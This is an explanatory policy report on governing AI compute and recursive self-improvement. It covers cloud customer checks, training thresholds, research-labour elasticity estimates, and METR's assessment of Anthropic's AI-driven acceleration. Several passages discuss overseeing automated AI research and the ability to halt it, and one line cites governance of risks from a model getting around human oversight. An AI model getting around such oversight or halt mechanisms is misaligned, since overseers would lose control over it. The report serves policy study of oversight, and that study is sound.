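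Those regulations appeared in draft in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make US cloud providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they rent, but would not cover American customers. A provider would also have to report any transaction it knew could allow a foreign customer to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. The report would have to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would send their reports through the US provider, which would have to stop supplying any reseller that refused. The department could also restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for a whole country, if attackers made heavy use of US clouds.

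President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the stated authority for the reports on AI training, but the identity checks rest on an earlier order that he signed in January 2021. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule seems to have followed.

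Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the 2023 order showed that reporting by cloud providers was "operationally feasible". That is hard to accept, since the providers' duty to report foreign training runs never got beyond a proposal.

The thresholds that did become law apply to developers. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", but this doesn't mean a cloud provider.) GPT-6 Astra was trained with about 94 times the threshold amount. Ansari notes that some researchers want to raise the threshold to 10^26, and that the Act allows changes but has no formula for making them automatically. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses 10^26. It requires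 developers above that level to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest of them to publish a safety framework.

| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, training reports | 10^26 operations | Developer | Revoked January 2025 |
| US order of 2023, cluster reports | 10^20 operations per second, with networking above 100 gigabits per second | Cluster owner | Revoked January 2025 |
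| US proposal of 2024, identity checks | None | Cloud provider, for foreign customers | Not enacted |
| US proposal of 2024, training reports | 10^26 operations, from the 2023 order | Cloud provider, for foreign customers | Not enacted |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer | Adopted 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developer | Signed September 2025 |

Regulators therefore depend on developers to report their own compute. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking the figures. Cloud providers could supply one from their billing records, but these laws don't require them to. Providers have a separate reason to look into customers' ownership. Since November 2026, US export rules have restricted chips for data centres that rent substantial compute to companies headquartered in China, as Morrison Foerster's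 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

### A developer that rents from one cloud

Using cloud providers to check developers works best when a developer rents all its compute from a single provider. That provider negotiates the contract, knows how it has linked the chips together and can total their use. If the developer tells a regulator that it trained several small models, but the chips behaved as if they were training one large model, the provider could notice the discrepancy.

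Cloud providers may not want to identify customers who train large models. Microsoft has close financial ties with OpenAI, as Amazon has with Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. When computing power is resold, the owner of the machines may not know the final customer. The reseller must then be responsible for identifying that customer, and the owner has to pass on any usage data the reseller lacks. Regulators would also need to monitor the providers through spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers and perhaps licences.

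### A developer that rents from several clouds

A developer could stay below a reporting threshold by splitting a training run across several cloud providers, much as money launderers split large payments into small ones. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is set just above today's models, someone training the next generation in secret would need more than ten providers, each with a very large cluster available.

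Splitting a training run among cloud providers to stay below the 10^26 FLOP threshold would be hard for the largest runs. GPT-6 Astra would have needed ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, however, would need only two. Smaller runs like this are also more worrying in the long term, because better algorithms keep making them more capable. If the customer split the run evenly, each provider would see the customer reach 75% of the threshold. Both would get the 50% warning, but neither would know that the other had received one.

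The developer could also use the two clouds one after the other, training for a few weeks with one provider, then copying the unfinished model to the other and continuing there. To catch this, Heim and colleagues want providers to track the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer with 38,000 H100s could complete a 10^26-operation run in 90 days, so it deserves attention even if it leaves after 45 days. Training methods that need less communication between sites also make it easier to use several clouds at the same time.

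A developer may rent from several clouds for ordinary commercial reasons, as OpenAI does with at least five providers. To tell whether a customer's total use has crossed the threshold, someone has to combine the providers' figures. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information through private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Antitrust law may limit what competitors can share, although US authorities have said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information are unlikely to be a problem. Alternatively, each provider could send its totals to a regulator, which would avoid much of the antitrust difficulty but give the government more commercial data. Neither method would catch a developer that did half its training with a provider in a country outside the scheme.

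### A company that owns its compute

The scheme has a large gap because some developers, such as Google, train on their own chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for about 52% of the compute that the five largest developers used at the end of 2025. The share running on developers' own machines was somewhat lower because Google and Meta also rent compute.

Egan and Heim suggest that companies with enough compute of their own to pass the threshold could monitor and record their internal use. They think this would probably need new legal authority in the United States. The records would help an inspector, but the company would be checking itself. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest whistleblower protections, direct inspections and rules like those for corporations that own banks. A regulator could also use a register of chip sales to work out how much compute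 the company has, and therefore the largest training run it could be hiding.

At that point the regulator is supervising the developer directly. The methods for measuring compute still help, but the regulator loses the main advantage of the cloud scheme, which is an independent company with its own records. A rule that covered only rented compute would also give developers a reason to buy their own.

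### Privacy, cost and false alarms

Cloud companies objected strongly to the 2024 proposal. i2Coalition (2024), an industry group for internet infrastructure, told the Commerce Department that the proposal would harm many companies and internet users who value the privacy of personal and commercial information. Foreign customers have particular reason to worry about privacy. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States.

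Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme covers only frontier-scale customers, nearly all of them companies, and that European privacy law mainly protects individuals. They also suggest that a provider could report a customer to the customer's own government, if that government is an ally. They do not defend the proposal to identify every foreign customer. Their narrower scope answers much of the objection, but providers might still have to collect personal data. Egan and Heim's list of possible requirements includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners and key staff. Detailed logs of how busy the chips are might also reveal something about the customer's work.

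Checking customers can be very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expect a far smaller bill for compute because the scheme would affect few customers, and the providers able to serve them are rich. Keeping the bill small depends on keeping the threshold close to the frontier. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP while training runs grow, it will cover many more customers and smaller cloud providers. Customers might also move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, a concern that companies raised with the Commerce Department as early as 2021. Heim and colleagues propose international coordination, possibly with access to advanced chips as the reward for joining. A country that hoped to attract data centres with lighter rules might still stay out.

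False alarms are a problem even with an accurate classifier. In one test, researchers reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, but they ran most of the jobs themselves, under more uniform conditions than a commercial cloud would have. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs, 10 of which it ought to report, and its classifier misjudges 5% of each kind. The classifier will flag nine or ten of those 10 jobs and about 50 others, so roughly five in six alarms will be false.

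Heim and colleagues accept that a 5% error rate may be too high if every alarm goes to a regulator. They propose screening by size first, comparing the result with the customer's own declaration, and asking questions before reporting anyone. That would probably clear up most honest misunderstandings at modest cost. Deliberate deception is harder to detect, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically measured how well classifiers work when customers disguise their training. Disguise usually wastes compute, which may deter a company spending tens of millions of dollars on a run, but a government that wanted the model badly enough might pay for the extra compute.

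## Estimating how far compute limits recursive self-improvement

Checks on cloud customers and limits on chip sales restrain a developer only while it needs more chips to build better models. Recursive self-improvement could weaken that need. If AI does the research, a company might keep improving its models on the chips it already has, which researchers call a software-only intelligence explosion. Sceptics expect research to stall for lack of chips, however many AI researchers a company can run. Much of the disagreement is about how easily research labour can replace compute, known as the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured well.

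### Three uses of compute in AI research

A company that automates its research needs chips to run the AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train the final model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats a shortage of chips for any of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck, alongside shortages of human labour and data.

Running AI researchers takes inference compute, so if better algorithms halve the computation each one needs, the same chips can run twice as many. Better technology also shrinks the share of research tasks that only humans can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models these two effects separately, but it leaves out shortages of chips for experiments and training, so it can't show whether compute is what limits recursive self-improvement.

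Most of the dispute is about experiments. Researchers test an idea by training models with and without it, usually starting with small models, but the benefits of some ideas appear only at scale. The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low training compute, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). A company that could run only small experiments might have underrated it.

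Final training takes a smaller share of the chips but is hard to speed up. On a fixed stock of chips, a 100-day training run delays the next base model by 100 days, however quickly the AI researchers work.

### What extra labour is worth when compute is fixed

Economists describe the trade-off with a production function:

Y = (a·K^r + (1−a)·L^r)^(1/r)

Y is research output, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The exponent r determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−r). If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and a company short of one can make do with the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits research output.

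Suppose that K and L both start at 1, so that Y is 1, and that a is 0.5. AI then multiplies research labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and output is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 10)² ≈ 30

The same hundredfold increase in labour therefore doubles research output in one case and multiplies it by 30 in the other. The table adds three more elasticities, two of which are estimates discussed below. Its last column shows how much more the company would gain if it then doubled its compute for experiments.

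| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour | Further gain from doubling compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.89 | 7 | about 300 | 54% |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 41% |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 8% |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit | 5% |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on what labour can achieve, but the table shows that the height of that ceiling depends heavily on the exact value. At 0.89 the ceiling is about 300 times the starting output, and a great deal could happen before research reached it. At 0.5 the hundredfold increase in labour already achieves nearly all the possible gain. The ceiling also depends on a. At an elasticity of 0.5 it equals 1/a, so it would be 5 rather than 2 if a were 0.2.

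### Estimates from companies' past spending

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this production function inside a feedback loop and then tried to estimate the elasticity. In their model, software improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × Y^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Once an AI can fully replace a human researcher, better algorithms let the same chips run more copies of it. That raises L and therefore Y, which improves the algorithms again.

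With a fixed number of chips, the conditions for the loop to keep accelerating depend on the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop keeps accelerating only if φ + λ > 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible based on mixed evidence from earlier work. If it is below 1, scarce compute caps Y, and the loop keeps accelerating only if φ > 1. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

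To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A company that minimises its costs will choose a mix that satisfies

ln(compute / staff) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute)

Compute and labour are substitutes if compute per employee rises faster than the relative price of labour. Whitfill and Wu estimated this relationship from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from the data company PitchBook, training compute from Epoch AI, and compute prices from GPU rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where available, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes labour a very good substitute for compute.

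The second version of the equation instead measures compute as the number of experiments near the size of the latest model that a company has enough compute to run, because useful experiments may have to grow as models do. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

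The two versions give different results because a FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive because models grew so fast. As the price of a FLOP fell, companies bought so much more compute that staff made up a smaller share of their costs, as they would if compute could substitute for staff. But when compute is priced per frontier experiment, companies were spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that staff could not replace it.

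The near-zero estimate deserves little weight. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption gives every company the same number of frontier experiments in every year, so the regression has to estimate how companies trade staff against a quantity that never changes. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why it fits the data so well. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot over time. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for other research in 2024 as for its final runs. If the assumed ratio were wrong by a constant factor, the 2.58 estimate would not be affected, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both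 estimates.

The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be 1 or less. A different method of pricing compute gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu say their checks all agree qualitatively with the main results, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold they treat as decisive. The data also come from companies with human employees, none of which had yet multiplied its research labour by 100 while its number of chips stayed fixed.

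### The case for a software explosion

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research institute Forethought, estimates that AI research labour is growing at least 25-fold a year, because effective training compute grows tenfold and inference compute 2.5-fold. It considers two scenarios for the next decade. AI labour grows at least 12-fold a year without a software feedback loop, and at least 50-fold a year with one. Over ten years, it would grow about 10^11-fold in the first scenario and 10^17-fold in the second. A software explosion that started with GPT-6 might increase efficiency 100,000-fold.

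These figures measure research labour, which may add little to output when compute is fixed. In the production function, with an elasticity of 0.5, even 10^11 times the labour only doubles research output. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore depends on ways around the shortage of experiments, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists several. AI researchers might predict large-scale results better from small tests, and software progress might reduce the compute each experiment needs. Research might also shift towards methods that need less compute, or towards improvements that need no experiments.

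Getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments could matter most. Whitfill and Wu note that a company able to extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth the size of its frontier model can run a thousand times as many as it could at full size. This changes nothing in their analysis if the skill stays at the human level. But if AI keeps improving at it, the company can run more useful experiments on the same chips, and a low elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor no longer puts a fixed ceiling on research.

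Cheaper experiments are a weaker way around the compute limit. An algorithm that halves the cost of testing a model of a given ability also lets the company train a more capable frontier model for the same money, and the next experiment has to match that model. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, the two effects cancel exactly. A company could keep the savings by experimenting on less capable models, but those models would fall further and further behind the one it wants to improve.

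### The case for a compute bottleneck

The sceptics' best argument is that software has improved quickly during a period when compute was also growing quickly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that estimates of the returns to research effort may include gains that rising compute caused or made possible. If so, holding compute fixed would slow software progress too, and φ + λ would be lower than estimated.

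Training compute and AI capabilities have grown together, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. Nobody has seen how AI would have progressed without the growth in compute, and companies with plenty of chips had little reason to learn to manage with fewer.

Data further complicates the argument, because a function with only compute and labour leaves it out. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold, while better model designs and training methods had improved it only 3.7-fold. AI labour could probably help a lot with filtering and cleaning text, which favours an intelligence explosion, though running a model over billions of documents also takes chips. The test used only about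 a ten-millionth of today's frontier compute, so it would have missed much of the benefit of designs that work best at scale.

### TasteVal and the value of each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI chooses experiments, a skill researchers call taste. In each of eight research tasks, the model decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes the code. The tasks include selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

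The result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5's multiplier was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

A compute multiplier acts on K, so it helps most where compute is the bottleneck. In the example above with an elasticity of 0.5 and 100 times the labour, multiplying K by 2.3 would raise output from 2 to about 4.5, which no amount of extra labour alone could do.

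One of the experiments comes close to directly testing whether AI labour can substitute for experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, which increased AI labour without increasing experimental compute. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high, at 53% more total cost. The confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance, but efficiency rose across all four levels of thinking they tried.

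There are good reasons not to carry these numbers straight over to a frontier developer:

- The tasks have quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant.
- The multiplier measures time saved on one chip. Reaching a result in half the time is different from reaching it with half the hardware, and frontier developers run many experiments at once.
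- The quality of the final results, ignoring compute, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.
- None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. Neither did any of the human experts', so 40 hours on one chip may simply be too little for invention.

They nonetheless worked out what the trend would mean if it did carry over. In the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model of AI takeoff, it raises from 51% to 88% the chance that better taste alone would produce accelerating progress, and it moves the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They also applied it to Cunningham and colleagues' model, which had put AI's contribution to research below the level at which progress sustains itself. Adding taste raises that contribution above the level for most plausible values, but only if AI directs every experiment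 and no research money goes to people. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress never sustains itself once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

### What OpenAI reports from inside

OpenAI has published more about its own automation than TasteVal could measure from outside. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives figures from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, agents working without human help completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users to 79% for monitoring training runs.

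Spending on AI labour is rising even faster. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, according to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). In November, the median was $2,400. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. These are list prices, so OpenAI presumably pays less, but they show how many chips AI researchers can occupy. By mid-August, agents were already working 3.1 days for every day of human work.

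All of these measures describe an increase in L, but they don't show how much Y has increased. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind such measures, and called compute "another gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It also reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its compute had grown a lot too. The record could therefore reflect AI labour, compute or both, and the same confounding undermines the historical estimates.

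### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to reason or converse, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 of these models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

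The recent pace of improvement might be the early stage of an intelligence explosion, but it might also have several more ordinary explanations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so the recent pace looks extraordinary partly because earlier progress was so slow. He adds that the test sample is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens.

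In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers a more specific explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its human researchers kept finding improvements. On this account, when OpenAI fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of research and a backlog of unused compute at once. This explanation fits the sharp bend in the curve better than gradual automation does, and if it is right, the curve is evidence that compute is important. METR's analysis can't rule it out, because a fall in loss doesn't show whether the improvement came from people, AI or chips. Separating these causes would require data on each model's training compute and some account of who did the research.

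Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published a loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and it also falls over time. He notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, so neither company's curve includes progress from reinforcement learning.

The 2026 evidence makes a hard compute bottleneck less likely than it seemed in 2025, mainly because AI has become better at getting results from a limited number of experiments. But it doesn't show that a frontier developer could do without more chips, since no one has observed one trying to.

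### What chip limits would buy

If compute tightly limits how fast AI can improve itself, rapid self-improvement will probably happen only at companies with a great many chips. The five largest developers, which had 38% of running compute at the end of 2025, are the obvious candidates. Governments would have few companies to monitor, and a freeze on new chips would remove most of what would otherwise drive research forward.

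Even if labour substitutes easily for compute, chips still matter, because AI systems that do research run on them. If AI does all the research and a government halves a company's entire stock of chips, the company can run half as many AI researchers and has half the compute for their experiments. The production function then gives half the research output, whatever the elasticity. In Whitfill and Wu's loop, the company would take at most twice as long to reach any given quality of software.

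The elasticity determines how long recursive self-improvement would take without a slowdown. Doubling that time adds ten years to a ten-year process but only six months to a six-month one, which may be less time than it takes to negotiate a treaty or write a regulation.

By the same arithmetic, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips and equally good software would need at most ten times as long to make the same progress. If the leader took three months, the smaller company would take up to two and a half years, and less if it could copy the leader's methods. A tenth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was about 174,000 H100-equivalents. Tesla reported 120,000 in September 2025.

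Restricting work on one model may not slow AI research much. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59.2% in a week. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. To slow research as a whole, a government would have to limit the total compute available for it.

Thresholds for single training runs are poorly suited to governing recursive self-improvement. The compute budget for one TasteVal attempt is about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP at an H100's peak speed, roughly a millionth of the 10^26 threshold in California's law. Frontier developers run much larger experiments, but a company could run thousands of them and use millions of hours of AI researchers' work without having to report any single run.

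## Overseeing automated AI research in the few companies able to do it at scale

Automated research may never involve a training run large enough to cross a compute threshold, so an overseer has to know how much compute the research uses, how much of the research AI leads, how fast the models are improving, and whether anyone can stop the work. Cloud providers can supply a little of this evidence, but developers hold the rest. In 2026, outsiders learned what developers held mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

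| What an overseer needs to know | What a cloud provider can show | What only the developer can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for AI-run research | Total chips and hours rented, which set an upper limit | How much went to AI researchers and their experiments |
| Share of research that AI leads | Nothing | Who chose the experiments and judged the results |
| Speed of progress | Nothing direct | Test scores of unreleased models |
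| Ability to halt the work | Whether it can cut off the machines | Whether it can stop one job or model, and how quickly |

The share of research that AI leads is hard to measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. A regulator couldn't rely on that figure as it stands. If Claude proposes a thousand experiments and a researcher picks ten, it is debatable which of them led the work. The regulator would need a fixed definition of leading research and a sample of projects for outsiders to grade.

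Compute is easier to count. A developer could label every job on its clusters as product work, human-directed research or AI-directed research, and an auditor could check a sample of the labels against the company's records.

### What a cloud provider can observe

CoreWeave advertises software called Mission Control that monitors the chips, network and servers in a customer's cluster. It checks for memory errors, recurring GPU faults and sudden changes in how long chips take to combine their results, and it can automatically take a faulty server out of use. One customer is a large AI lab training frontier-scale models, so at least one cloud provider already monitors frontier training hardware closely and can remove machines from a running job. But the provider could not tell from these signals whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

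Network traffic might help a cloud provider detect automated AI research. A model serving the public sends its answers out over the internet, while AI systems doing research mostly send theirs to other machines in the same cluster. If a provider sees tens of thousands of chips running inference around the clock with little outgoing traffic, the developer is probably using the model internally. The provider would then have reason to ask the developer about the work, but the traffic wouldn't prove that it is automated research, because the developer could also be generating synthetic data or practice answers for reinforcement learning.

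A cloud provider could halt a customer's automated AI research by disconnecting the customer, but that could also cut off the people who use the customer's products. A developer that rents from several clouds could move its research to another one. Google owns its machines, so it has no outside provider that could disconnect it.

### Models that never leave the company

When a company releases a model, outsiders know the release date and can test the model. If the company keeps a model for its own staff, outsiders have no such date and can't test it, even if the company is using it to help build the next model.

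Current rules only partly cover such models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to models it uses internally, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. An internal model that greatly sped up OpenAI's research while obeying every instruction might fall outside the framework.

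Public data can show that progress has sped up, but they are poor evidence of the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. That reading fails once recent internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

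### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The estimate of 1.9 comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on training, headcount and AI use, including the compute used for each kind of training. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

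*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The evidence METR could publish rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, then compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

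That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The benchmarks alone are therefore fairly weak evidence for "twice as fast". METR had other evidence, but readers can't see most of it.

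*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. It also found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but staff described early signs that this might change soon.

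A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability grows through extra training compute and through better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply a share *s* of the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast for the total to double. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 because AI may not have caused the whole speed-up.
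2. She assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output is the square root of their product. With compute unchanged, labour must then rise by the square of 2–3, or 4–9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which brings her to a rough figure of 10.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, estimating their own speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence because people voted with emoji. Cotra's figure also depends on how easily labour replaces compute. Still, the calculation is a good reason for an overseer to track research labour separately from progress, since AI labour may have grown several times over by the time progress has doubled.

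Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI, according to Cotra, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. An outsider would need both to judge whether progress will keep accelerating. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

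Anthropic's reason for not publishing the details has some merit, because publishing them could make the problem worse if they would help rivals go faster. But that risk is a reason to show them to a government in confidence instead. Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the company.

Anthropic has since given evaluators more freedom. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR had only an internal copy of the company's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. In the acceleration assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. On October 15, Anthropic's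 *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. Six METR staff can now use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet it, according to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

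In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

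METR had already complained in May, when it concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's position on automated research (METR, 2026). One reason was that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

The August review appeared 113 days after July 15. At 1.9 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made about seven months' worth of progress in that time. At that speed, an annual audit would be close to useless, and even a quarterly one would often describe models the company had already replaced.

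Anthropic disclosed where it stood relative to the threshold because it was preparing to sell shares. In a securities filing in early November, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, five days after METR's report, it amended the filing to say it had met it. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

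Cotra thinks current models have already crossed the threshold, which is reasonable, but METR's numbers aren't enough to confirm it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone explains a factor of 1.8. METR's baseline also includes a relatively slow period for Anthropic before late 2025, while the policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate. Because the policy also counts expected progress, Anthropic could declare the threshold met without settling these questions. Counting expected progress is sensible for an early warning, which would come too late if it required proof, but it leaves the decision with the company because outsiders have no access to its expectations.

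### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

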